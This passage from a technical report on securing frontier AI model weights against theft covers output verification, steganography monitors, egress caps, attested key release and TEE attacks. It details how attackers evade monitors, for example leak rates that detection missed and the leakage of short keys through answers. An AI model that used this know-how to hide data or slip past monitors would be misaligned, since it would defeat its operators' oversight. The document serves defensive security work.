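where *l* is the model's score, *g* is a random number from the seed and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. It then picks the token with the highest total. The verification server subtracts the total of the token sent from the total of the expected one. The difference is zero if they match and small if rounding could explain the mismatch. A large difference suggests a bug or tampering.

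### How much the check lets through

*Verifying LLM Inference*, published in November 2025, assumes that the attacker fully controls the inference server and has an accomplice outside who can send it any request. It also assumes that the verification server and logs are trustworthy, that the sample stays secret, and that the attacker has no other way to signal, such as varying the timing of answers.

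The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted how many different tokens the check would have accepted at each position. Where it would accept *n* tokens, an attacker can convey at most log₂ *n* bits, which is zero if only one token is accepted. The sum over all positions is an upper limit on what any attacker can convey using only accepted tokens. The researchers did not stage thefts and count how many the check caught, so the paper has no detection rate in the usual sense.

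For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models, the check limited an attacker to under 0.5 percent of what they could otherwise send, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. The check was slightly less effective with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) later found that an attacker could double that rate, which reduces the slowdown to about 100 times.

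The false-alarm rate is less clear. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1 percent of honest tokens, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. If false alarms were independent, about one in ten honest 1,000-token answers would contain a wrongly flagged token at the lower rate, and nearly all would at the higher rate. At either rate, the security team can't investigate every flagged token, so the company needs a good rule for combining flags.

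Checking a small random sample of answers can catch a careless thief. If 1 percent of answers contain recognizable tampering, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has about the same chance of including at least 100. The example cluster sends about a million 1,000-token answers on a normal day, so the larger sample is about 1.2 percent of a day's traffic, or 0.012 percent in the busy variant.

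### Protecting the verification server

The verification server has to read the weights, so it becomes the fifth kind of job with access to the flagship after the earlier sorting. If each kind carries a 1 percent yearly risk, the total yearly risk rises from 3.9 to 4.9 percent. But this server doesn't answer users, so the company can give it an identity that can read only the weights and the logs, and let it send out only one pass-or-fail bit for each answer it checks. At 12,460 answers a day, hostile code would need more than a million years to send 1 TB through those bits.

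A compromised verification server could do more harm by reporting that everything matches. If the company builds it from the same image as the inference server, the hostile library will be in both. *Verifying LLM Inference* suggests using a version of the code from before the attacker got in, or having independent teams run several verification servers.

However, running independent software on the verification server can make hidden data harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that running Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different inference program produced honest differences about as large as those from a change in numerical precision that they wanted to detect. The less software the two servers share, the more honest mismatches an attacker can use to hide data. A reasonable compromise is to use the same arithmetic routines on both servers, build them separately, from reviewed source code,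 and leave out every other library the verification server can do without.

Per-job identity helps separate the two servers. The inference server's identity should have no permission to change the logs or the verification code, or to see which answers are sampled. The seeds should come from a trusted system, and the company shouldn't let users choose their own, because the check loses much of its value if an attacker can influence the seeds.

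The company can also use the check to find ordinary faults, which offsets some of the cost of running it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks.

### Combining evidence from many answers

A patient attacker can change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. The company could run a statistical test on each day's mismatches, but a daily test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate has a 97 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

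*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) offers a test that the company can check after every answer. The test keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. It checks whether each answer contains a mismatch at a position where the two leading tokens were further apart than a set threshold. Honest servers produce few such mismatches, because rounding seldom reverses a clear lead.

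Suppose honest servers trigger this event in 10 percent of answers, and the server under test has triggered it in half of its answers so far. The next answer then multiplies the evidence by 5 if it triggers the event and by 0.56 if it doesn't. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 1 (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56), so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. If the server under test keeps triggering the event half the time, the evidence grows from 1 to 200 in about ten answers.

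The method averages the evidence from seven thresholds and raises an alarm at 200. An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5 percent) chance of ever triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5 percent for errors in measuring the honest rates, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. This guarantee holds only if the monitored traffic resembles the calibration traffic, so the company has to recalibrate after a software update or a shift in what users ask. It also has to calibrate on a clean system, because if the hostile library is already in the image, the monitor will treat its mismatches as normal.

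Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four models against two attackers. The first attacker couldn't see the seed, so rounding couldn't explain some of his changes. The monitor caught him in every run, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. The second knew the seed and could make his changes look more like ordinary noise. The table shows how often the monitor caught the second attacker within 250 answers at three leakage rates, in bits per token.

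| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bit: 0% | 0.018 bit: 46% | 0.036 bit: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bit: 6% | 0.026 bit: 100% | 0.047 bit: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bit: 0% | 0.024 bit: 0% | 0.046 bit: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bit: 0% | 0.017 bit: 0% | 0.030 bit: 0% |

No honest run raised an alarm, but all the runs for a model reused the same 250 test answers in different combinations. They are therefore weaker evidence about a new deployment than 1,000 separate trials would be.

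The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. On an honest server, about 1.7 percent of their tokens mismatched, compared with about 0.5 percent for the other two models. A rounding difference may change which parts handle a token and so have a larger effect on the scores. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because four models are too few to establish it.

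Monitoring more than 250 answers would help only if the attacker triggers events more often than the rate the monitor accepts as honest. That rate is deliberately cautious and based on just 125 answers per model. If 12 of 125 honest answers trigger an event, the researchers' formula sets the accepted rate at about 21 percent, so an attacker could double the true rate without adding to the evidence. With 12,500 answers and the same proportion of events, the accepted rate would be about 10.5 percent. A company with a million answers a day could easily collect that many calibration answers, so it could probably catch some attacks that the experiment missed.

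Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classes as dangerous. This rule missed the attacker who lacked the seed every time and flagged nearly every honest run. The 2025 paper let each company choose the rule for combining tokens, so the test shows only that one crude rule did poorly. The method classed many of the attacker's tokens as suspicious, its middle category, and a rule that counted those might have done better.

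The gap between the two attackers is a good reason to keep the seed away from the inference server, for example by running the sampler in an isolated component. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an attacker took over the whole server. The company can also stop returning token probabilities, because both tested attacks needed them to recover the hidden data, though slower methods could work without them. In the example cluster, the external interpretability job receives these probabilities, so its traffic deserves closer checking than the other callers'.

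### What 0.03 bit per token adds up to

The monitor never caught the attacker who leaked 0.03 bit per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, copying the flagship's 8 trillion bits of weights would take about 730 years at 1 billion tokens a day. The busy variant sends 100 billion tokens a day, which would cut the time to 7.3 years. Compressing the weights tenfold as well would cut it to 267 days.

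| Bits leaked per token | Normal output | Busy variant | Busy variant, weights compressed tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 (no check) | 500 days | 5 days | 12 hours |
| 0.16 (slowed 100 times) | 137 years | 500 days | 50 days |
| 0.08 (slowed 200 times) | 274 years | 2.7 years | 100 days |
| 0.03 (missed in the October test) | 730 years | 7.3 years | 267 days |

The first row uses 16 bits because one choice from a model's vocabulary can convey roughly that much at most. The middle rows are upper limits that a real attacker might not reach, while the last row is a rate the researchers estimated for one particular attack. On OLMoE, the monitor also missed 98 percent of runs at 0.046 bit per token, a rate that would make the last column about 170 days.

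All of these times hold only if the accomplice receives every answer the company sends, but ordinarily he would see only the answers to his own requests. If his accounts make up 1 percent of the busy variant's traffic, the 267 days become 73 years. Identity checks on heavy users and limits per account are therefore as useful here as a better detector. They would help less against an attacker who can also read other customers' answers, for example by breaking into a company that buys a large share of the service.

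The check runs after the answer is sent, but this delay hardly matters when the target is a terabyte of weights. The monitor typically caught the attacker without the seed after only about 60 bytes had leaked from Qwen3-30B-A3B, though that is enough for a decryption key.

### Making the server reproducible

If an honest server always gave exactly the same result for the same input, any mismatch would be evidence of a fault or an attack, and an attacker couldn't hide data in rounding noise. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released routines whose results don't depend on how many requests the server handles together. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the routines gave identical output in 1,000 runs but cut throughput by about 61.5 percent. SGLang's developers later reduced the loss to about 34 percent. To serve the same traffic, a company would need about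 2.6 times as many accelerators with the original loss and 1.5 times as many with the reduced one.

In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed reproducible output slowed the ten others running beside it, and total throughput fell by 56 percent. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly reserve reproducible modes for debugging and verification. It proposes a scheme whose overhead depends on how much of the traffic needs reproducible output, so a company could apply it only to the accounts it trusts least. The overhead is also falling. *CoRun* (2026) reports throughput 15 to 324 percent higher than with Thinking Machines-type routines.

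Existing deterministic modes don't always produce identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those of vLLM and SGLang in four configurations. With Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four gave identical scores every time, but with Gemma3-4B all four produced mismatches. Their own system, which comes with a formal proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than the ordinary modes of both programs. The tests compared scores bit for bit, which is stricter than a weight-theft check needs to be, because slightly different scores usually lead to the same token.

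### Outputs that the company can't recompute

A verification server can't reproduce a log entry that depends on the state of a machine at a particular moment. The company can instead restrict what each entry may contain and the total size of all entries.

NIST lists strict adherence to formats as a technique against exfiltration, along with devices that take apart and rebuild network packet headers. For the inference server's logs, a format rule could allow one 8-byte record per request, containing a status code, an error code and a few rounded numbers. A program outside the server would discard anything else. A million requests a day would then produce 8 MB of logs, and an attacker who controlled every bit would need 342 years to send 1 TB. The busy variant would produce 800 MB a day, enough to send compressed weights in 125 days. For that variant, the company should send out only per-minute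 totals and keep the individual records inside. A hundred 4-byte metrics a minute come to less than 600 KB a day, regardless of the number of customers.

Free-text fields, such as error messages, should stay inside the protected network as well. Engineers often need those fields to fix faults, but they can read them on a machine inside the network. The gateway can record some facts itself, such as the time and length of each answer, so the company doesn't have to trust the inference server's records of them.

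Re-running the tokens won't reveal data hidden in the timing or length of replies. *Verifying LLM Inference* recommends sending replies at a steady pace and padding or trimming them. The gateway should do this, not the inference server.

A size quota doesn't make sense for a fine-tuned copy of the flagship model, because the file is itself a terabyte of valuable weights. The company should treat any request to export such a copy as a request to release the flagship, and require two people to approve the destination and the encryption.

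Smaller checkpoints are harder to judge. Suppose a fine-tuning job with access to the flagship produces a 20 GB model for a customer. A reviewer can't tell by looking at the file whether its billions of numbers are the weights the job should have produced, and five such files could hold a tenfold-compressed flagship. The company could repeat the training and compare the results. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes work that has made this possible for some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Repeating the training would roughly double the computing needed for each run.

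Per-job identity can reduce the number of files that need strict review. If the company trains the small model in a job that has no permission to read the flagship, the file can't contain the flagship's weights unless another job passed them on. The release system can check which identity produced each file and what that identity could read, then require strict review only for files from jobs with flagship access. A hostile job could mislabel its own files, so the storage system has to attach this information.

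Interpretability data can be larger than the weights. If a researcher saves 16,000 two-byte values from each of a model's 100 layers for every token, 1 TB holds the data for only about 310 answers of 1,000 tokens. These values can be partly checked. Karvonen and colleagues recompute a model's internal values and compare short numerical summaries of them. This method detected a model running at reduced precision within two tokens. But the comparison has to tolerate rounding noise, so an attacker could still hide weight data in small changes to the values. Rounding the values more coarsely before release removes much of the space for hidden data, and most researchers need only charts and averages outside the enclave.

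A person should approve whatever leaves in this way, but mainly to ask why someone needs the file outside, where it is going and whether a smaller one would do, because people can't see data hidden in a table of plausible numbers. A quota limits the damage when a reviewer approves the wrong file. If staff may release 100 MB a day in total, an attacker who controls every byte needs 27 years to extract the flagship's weights, or 2.7 years with tenfold compression. Thiergart and colleagues also call for monitoring for steganography at the enclave's boundary, with the bandwidth cap as a backstop. The quota should count toward the same overall cap as the answers, so that approved files don't become another exemption.

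## Release decryption keys only to attested code

Caps and output checks slow hostile code that already has the flagship model's weights in memory. The company can also control which machines can decrypt the weights. Under attested key release, it stores the checkpoint encrypted, and a key service gives the decryption key only to a system whose attestation matches a set policy. Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware about which device, firmware and software are running. The system then decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's administrator and operating system can't read.

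### How the key reaches a job

In the example cluster, the inference server would get the flagship like this:

1. The company encrypts the 1 TB checkpoint with a 256-bit key and gives that key to the key service. The storage system holds only the encrypted file.
2. As the server's TEE starts, the hardware computes hashes (short fingerprints) of the firmware and software it loads. Together these hashes are the measurement.
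3. The server asks for the key, and the key service replies with a random challenge that works only once.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the challenge, the measurement and a temporary public key that the TEE has just created. Certificates link the signing key to the chip's manufacturer.
5. A verifier checks the signature and certificates, and confirms that the challenge is fresh and that nobody has revoked the signing key.
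6. The key service compares the measurement with its list of approved builds.
7. If they match, it encrypts the checkpoint's key with the temporary public key, so that only this TEE can open it.
8. The TEE fetches the encrypted checkpoint and decrypts it in protected memory.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a similar exchange in the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification proposed by OPAQUE, which sells software for running AI inside TEEs. OPAQUE intends it for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, so it guards against theft by the customer rather than theft through the developer's own code. The company says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers. The public version, however, only demonstrates the exchange with both sides in one ordinary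 process, using made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic but don't verify an accelerator's signature.

Attestation also fixes a weakness in workload identity. An attacker with root can fake the SPIRE agent's software lookup, as Unit 42 showed, but can't change a hardware measurement without breaking the TEE. The company still needs SVIDs because two jobs can run the same image with different permissions. A key service that requires both an SVID and attestation ties the job's name to the code it loaded. OPAQUE (2026) has announced TRACE, a record format that combines SPIFFE identities with hardware attestation.

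### Which attackers lose access

The table compares a key service that checks only the job's identity with one that also checks its attestation.

| Attacker | Identity only | Identity and attestation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thief with a stolen backup | Encrypted file | Encrypted file |
| Cloud operator or host administrator | Weights from host memory, or the key through a stolen identity | Encrypted file |
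| Intruder who controls the SPIRE server | The key | Encrypted file |
| Hostile library in the approved image | Weights | Weights |
| Intruder who exploits the running server | Weights | Weights |

Encryption alone protects the weights in a stolen backup, provided the thief can't get the key elsewhere. Attestation adds protection against people who control the machine or the identity system. That is a large gain for a company that rents its machines, because it doesn't control the cloud provider's administrators.

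Attested key release also helps inside the example cluster. After the earlier sorting, four kinds of job read the flagship. If 30 other kinds sometimes share a node with them and an intruder there can always become root, an attacker can reach the weights through any of 34 kinds of job. At the invented 1 percent yearly risk for each, the total is 28.9 percent a year. Keeping the weights in TEEs brings it back to 3.9 percent, the risk from the four kinds alone. But the key service becomes a new target, because whoever controls it has the key. If it is as hard to compromise as one of the jobs, the total is 4.9 percent.

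### Hostile code that passes the check

In the running example, the approved hash is that of an image containing the hostile library. If somebody removed the library, the hash would change and the key service would refuse to release the decryption key to the clean image.

The check is therefore only as reliable as the process that builds the image. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, treats the environment where developers build the protected software as a separate component of the system, alongside the inference service and the procedure for delivering the model.

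If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running server after the check, the measurement still describes the code loaded at launch. A company can repeat the check while the job runs. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification with tamper-evident logs, and MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) was a draft for public comment in May. If the attack changes something the hardware measures again, an hourly check could interrupt an attacker copying the weights, which takes 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s. But an exploit can work entirely by changing data in the running program's memory, which leaves the measured files unchanged.

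An attacker can also get around the check by using an old build. Suppose the company fixes a flaw like ShadowMQ in its inference server but leaves the previous build on the approved list. A host administrator can start the old build, let it obtain the key, and exploit the flaw to get inside the TEE. The company has to remove each vulnerable build from the list as soon as the replacement works, and it can then no longer roll back to that build if the new one fails.

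*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a September Internet-Draft, states that neither authentication nor attestation determines whether a particular release of model information to a particular destination is authorized.

### Approving only builds with few ways out

A defender of attested key release can reply that, besides a familiar image, the policy can require a build with almost no way to send data out, so that even hostile code inside it has nowhere to send the weights.

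For the inference server, the operating system inside the TEE would have no general network driver, command shell or tool for installing packages. Data could leave only through a small program that passes token IDs from the model to the gateway. The measurement covers all of this, so an administrator who added a network driver would change the hash and get no key. With ordinary network rules, the inference server's credential still works after someone removes the rules.

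The reply is good because it uses attestation to restrict what the code can do, rather than just to check where the code came from. It holds only if the output program runs in a separate process from the hostile library, which could otherwise write to the exit directly. Even then, the library could exploit a flaw in the operating system inside the TEE to copy the weights into memory shared with the host, and an accomplice who controls the host could send them out. The company therefore still needs an egress cap outside the machine. It also loses some monitoring, because its security tools on the host can't read the TEE's memory.

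Even if the restrictions hold, hostile code can hide data in the answers or in their timing. Those channels are very slow for leaking a terabyte of weights, but more than fast enough for leaking the key that decrypts them.

### The short-key trap

Encrypting the weights can reduce what a thief has to send out of the job from 8 trillion bits to a 256-bit key, if he can get the encrypted file by another route. At 0.03 bit per token, a rate that one output monitor never detected, sending the key takes about 8,500 tokens.

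| Channel out of the job | Time to leak the 256-bit key |
| --- | --- |
| Answers with 0.03 bit hidden in each token | 9 answers of 1,000 tokens |
| Answers with no output check, 16 bits per token | 16 tokens |
| Reply times, 1 bit per reply | 256 replies |
| Network connection capped at 740 kbit/s | A third of a millisecond |

One account can collect nine answers in a few minutes, so neither a limit on each customer's traffic nor a lower cap helps.

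A thief who has the key still needs the encrypted checkpoint, but encryption tends to make that easier to get. Staff may assume that nobody can read encrypted copies, and so put them in ordinary backups, leave them with cloud partners, or exempt them from the egress cap. The encrypted drives that the SL5 draft prescribes for moving weights between sites protect the weights only while the key is secure. A thief can also steal the encrypted file now and get the key years later. Changing the key after the theft doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts the stolen copy.

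The company can avoid this problem by never giving the job the key. In the sequence above, the key arrives inside the TEE, where the hostile library is also running. If the library can read the memory of the program that decrypts the checkpoint, it can read the key too. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to keep its keys in a dedicated secure element, a protected store that the host can't access. The accelerator would use the key to decrypt the weights, but no software on the server could read the key.

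The company should also guard encrypted copies of the weights as carefully as readable ones. It should restrict which identities can fetch them, count them toward the egress cap, and use a different key for each copy, so that a leaked key opens only one. Per-job identity is useful here because it can stop a compromised dashboard from downloading the encrypted checkpoint for a thief who has the key.

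A longer secret would help somewhat. If the company divided the checkpoint into a million pieces of 1 MB and gave each its own random key, the keys would total 32 MB. Leaking all of them at 0.03 bit per token would take 8.5 billion tokens, or eight and a half days of normal output. In the busy variant it would take only two hours, so using many keys is a poor substitute for keeping them out of the thief's reach. It also fails if the company generates all the keys from one short master key and the thief gets the master key.

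### Composition attacks on the accelerator

If the accelerator decrypts the weights itself, most of the server's software can run outside the protected area and handle only encrypted data. That software must still send the accelerator commands, so the composition attacks that Thiergart and colleagues warn about remain possible.

Checking each operation separately isn't enough to protect the weights. Inference consists largely of multiplying weight matrices by other numbers, and the server has to copy the results out of the accelerator, so both operations must be permitted. Multiplying a weight matrix by the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, returns the weights unchanged. An attacker who can choose the inputs and the order of operations can therefore do this multiplication and copy out a readable piece of the model.

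*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that changes the firmware of a Huawei accelerator to protect model weights from the host. It treats everything on the host as hostile, including the operating system, the drivers and PyTorch. The model's owner checks the accelerator's firmware, agrees on a key with the accelerator, and uses that key to encrypt the weights and the small programs that perform each operation. The accelerator stores the key on the chip.

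The owner also computes an authentication code over the sequence of programs, and nobody can forge this code without the key. When the host tells the firmware to run the model, the firmware first cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory. It then checks that the tasks in its queue match the approved sequence, and only then decrypts the weights. It encrypts the results before the host can collect them.

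| What a hostile host might try | What stops it |
| --- | --- |
| Read the weights after decryption | The firmware has already removed the host's access to that memory |
| Add a task that copies weights into the results | The tasks no longer match the approved sequence, so the firmware aborts |
| Name the weights' location as the place to collect results | The firmware lets the host copy out only the encrypted output |
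| Feed in an identity matrix as the input | The input needs a valid code, which the host can't produce |
| Read memory with debugging commands | The firmware blocks them |

This would protect the flagship from the hostile Python library in the running example. The library runs on the host, so even as part of an approved image it could read only encrypted weights. Putting the whole server image inside a TEE does not provide this protection. The company would have to encrypt prompts and decrypt answers on a separate machine, such as the gateway, and keep the library out of that machine's software.

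Dhar and colleagues assume that the owner prepares the weights and the operation programs that come with the model in a trusted clean room. If an attacker has poisoned the compiler used there, the owner will approve a hostile program, and the firmware will confirm that it is running in the right order. Dhar and colleagues also consider a model owner who hides a customer's data in the output. Their design prevents this leak by encrypting the output so that only the customer can read it. This encryption doesn't help against weight theft, because the customer may be the thief's accomplice.

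In the reported tests, the protection generally slowed answers from Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by less than 0.1 percent. A much smaller model, with 125 million parameters, took 50 to 71 percent longer to load than its normal quarter of a second. These models fit on one accelerator with 32 GB of memory. The flagship would need at least 32 such accelerators, which would have to exchange data while computing, so the tests provide little evidence about the slowdown at that scale. The paper's security analysis is informal and excludes side channels, such as timing or power use, that can reveal what a chip is processing.

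Checking the sequence of operations suits inference because the model performs much the same operations for every token. But PyTorch can also send operations to the accelerator one at a time, as a researcher's program reaches them, which leaves no complete sequence to approve in advance. Interpretability researchers would need a new approval for every change to an experiment.

Thiergart and colleagues also propose allowing only fused kernels that the company has verified can't leak data. A kernel is a program that runs on the accelerator, and a fused kernel combines several operations so that the server can't collect intermediate results between them. In the simplest case, one kernel would take in tokens and return only the next token. The server could then get no more information than a customer who sends prompts.

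A single fused kernel would be hard to write for a model spread across dozens of accelerators, and engineers would have to verify it again after each improvement. If the company used many smaller kernels, it would again have to check their combinations. Thiergart and colleagues note that fused kernels may be more complicated for the AI company but don't need the chip maker's cooperation, whereas Ascend-CC needed new firmware.

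Kernel verification examines whether the approved program itself leaks weights, whereas checking the order of the kernels confirms only that the accelerator runs what the owner approved. Verification could catch a hostile instruction inserted by a poisoned compiler, if the company examines the compiled program and not just its source code. The most convincing design would use both checks, starting with the inference server. Training and fine-tuning are harder because they have to save new weights, which the accelerator would need to encrypt before releasing them.

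### What Nvidia's accelerators protect

Companies can already buy a less ambitious form of this protection. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a Kubernetes design that runs each pod in a small virtual machine inside a CPU's TEE and connects it to an accelerator with its own protections. A key service releases the model's key after attestation. The host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the root administrator should then be unable to extract the model.

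According to the page's summary, the design does not cover flaws in the application, attacks on availability, or the security of networks and storage outside the TEE. Its claimed protection therefore does not extend to an exploited inference server or, in effect, to the hostile library. Nvidia says applications need no rewriting, which makes the design easier to adopt but also lets a company move an inference server with all its dependencies into the area where the weights are readable.

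Thiergart and colleagues find two gaps between Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators and what SL5 would require. Blackwell relies on the CPU's TEE to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection weakens the accelerator's too. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks.

Operating these systems is difficult even without an attacker. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC, in which 84 percent of respondents reported problems with validating attestation. Only 18 percent of organizations were using confidential computing in production, though another 57 percent were testing it. If checks often fail when there is no attack, engineers will be tempted to loosen the policy so that servers can start.

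### Physical attacks on TEEs

Attested key release also depends on the secrecy of the keys that sign the evidence. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can steal these keys. The researchers placed a device between the memory and the processor to observe the encrypted data passing through. Current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover Intel attestation keys. The machines they attacked had fully up-to-date security status.

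Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They could sign false reports with a stolen key. They ran accelerator workloads with no TEE protection while passing Nvidia's attestation, and could present another computer's Nvidia evidence as their own. They also extracted secrets from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD server.

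If a company releases keys remotely, an attacker can request them without touching its machines. He can buy a server of an accepted type, extract its attestation key, and use it to sign a report with the approved measurement, which he sends to the key service. As Help Net Security points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key was stolen. If the policy accepts any genuine, updated processor, he gets the decryption key. If the key service also requires the inference server's SVID, he has to steal that too, so per-job identity remains useful when attestation fails.

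The company can close this route by accepting only processors it knows. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organization managing a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. The verifier compares the certificate with the identifier in the attestation evidence, which took about five milliseconds in a prototype. A stolen attestation key remains tied to the processor it came from, so the attacker's own server would fail the comparison. The organization can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

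Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, such as a data center technician or someone who tampers with a server before delivery. Intel and AMD regard these physical attacks as out of scope, and Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. The organization therefore has to use locked rooms and supervised maintenance to guard against physical attacks that the processor doesn't stop.

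*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An administrator who could carry out the attack might forge evidence for a Milan machine on the company's own list. The key service would need to refuse that processor model altogether, even if the machines were in a locked room.

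## Choose and test the controls for a given security level

A company defending only against criminals needs fewer controls than one defending against an intelligence agency. RAND's 2024 report lists benchmark measures for each of its five security levels, and Thiergart and colleagues add requirements for SL5. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In the table below, "listed" therefore means only that one of these two sources names the measure, and "inferred" means it follows from other measures they name.

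### What each level needs

| Level | Per-job identity | Narrowed weight access | Egress cap | Output checks | Attested key release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2 | Inferred: keeps ordinary jobs away from the weights | Partly listed: relevant staff only, which can mean the whole development team | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| SL3 | Inferred: separates the weight readers and shows which one made each read | Listed: restricted interfaces only | Listed as one of three options for staff access | Listed: alerts on unusual volumes and unreadable output | Not listed |
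| SL4 | Inferred: limits an intruder's spread | Listed: interfaces built in special-purpose hardware | Listed: in hardware, on every connection | Listed: a filter for malicious output, and small random changes to answers | Confidential computing listed, key release inferred |
| SL5 | Listed for accelerators, inferred for jobs | Listed: the weight enclave | Listed: in hardware | Listed: monitoring for steganography, and constant response times | Attestation listed, key release inferred |

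The case for per-job identity at SL2 is that RAND requires the security team to track which people, devices, services and processes can reach which resources, and to remove permissions they no longer need. A company can't do that while 200 kinds of job share one account. RAND also ties its levels to a US government scale for "zero trust", the practice of checking every request instead of trusting those from inside the network. SL2 matches the "Initial" stage, SL3 "Advanced" and SL4 "Optimal".

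The SL5 draft's section on identification contains a single control, which covers only AI accelerators. They must prove their identity with keys built into the hardware, and check one another before exchanging data. The draft leaves out per-job identity, but this is very weak evidence that job identity doesn't matter at SL5. The draft covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and a company can introduce per-job identity in much less time. The draft also says that most controls from existing high-security standards are needed.

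RAND's August 2026 report provides a more detailed checklist for SL3. It adapts 262 controls from NIST's catalogue to counter 31 methods of attack that it considers highly feasible. The checklist is meant to defend against organized crime and insiders, and the report's estimate of six to 12 months is for all 262 controls.

### Where the published limits are hard to meet

Under RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3, even authorized staff can't simply read the weight files. They have to use one of three kinds of interface:

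- **Reviewed functions.** The security team approves each function as hard to abuse. A function that returns one weight by its position would fail, because a thief could call it a trillion times.
- **Any code, with limited output.** Researchers run what they like on a server whose total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size a year.
- **Any code, on an isolated network.** Nothing connects to the outside, and nobody carries electronic devices in or out of the room.

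RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the second kind, 50 to use the third, and 20 to copy the weights. RAND also notes that popular debugging and interpretability software fits none of the three kinds, because it gives users the full weights.

RAND illustrates the second option with a limit of 1 GB of output a month for each researcher, with at most perhaps 50 accounts. These limits would be too loose for the example cluster, where 50 accounts could send out 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of the flagship, when the ceiling is 1 percent. A poisoned library that all the researchers use could send out a tenfold-compressed copy in two months. To keep to 1 percent, the company would have to limit each account to about 17 MB a month and enforce the total separately.

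The SL4 limit is a bigger problem for a company with customers. RAND suggests that the total data leaving the protected setup each year should be no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size. For the flagship, that is 50 GB a year, or 137 MB a day. The normal cluster sends out 29 times as much, and the busy variant 2,920 times as much. Even if the answers were compressed tenfold, the normal cluster would send out about three times the limit. The company therefore can't offer its flagship to the public under this limit, though RAND says the threshold needs more research.

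The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Each view fits some companies, since a tight cap can work for a model used mostly for internal research but not for a busy public service.

The same experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing, which means running the model inside a trusted execution environment, is the right next step. RAND's SL4 benchmark attaches three conditions:

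1. The environment must resist physical attack.
2. The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside it and never leave.
3. It must run only audited, signed code that can output nothing except the model's response.

The second condition avoids giving a short key to the job's own software. The company still has to decide which environments may receive the weights. Attestation is the obvious way to decide, so the table marks key release as inferred. The third condition matters most for authorized but compromised code, and it depends on auditors finding the hostile library.

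### An order of work

RAND recommends putting mature controls in place for one security level before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply. It also warns that spending more on defenses against one type of attack doesn't make up for a gap in defenses against another. The order of the steps below is inferred from how they depend on each other.

| Step | Why it comes here | Cost to research speed |
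| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Find every copy of the weights and every key that opens one | One forgotten copy or key can defeat all the later steps | Researchers lose their private copies |
| 2. Measure outgoing traffic and set a loose cap | A tight cap requires knowing what normal traffic looks like | Staff have to schedule large transfers |
| 3. Give each kind of job its own identity, and reserve machines for the weight readers | It shows which jobs actually read the flagship | Some jobs fail until their permissions are right |
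| 4. Move jobs that need only answers to a service | It needs the list of readers from step 3 | Researchers rewrite scripts, and interpretability work slows down |
| 5. Tighten the cap | By now the company knows which large transfers it needs | Moving large files needs approval |
| 6. Check outputs | Thieves have little reason to hide data in answers while faster routes are open | Very little if the company checks 1 percent of answers |
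| 7. Release keys only to attested builds | The list of approved builds is shorter after step 4 | Servers sometimes fail to start, and each new build needs approval |

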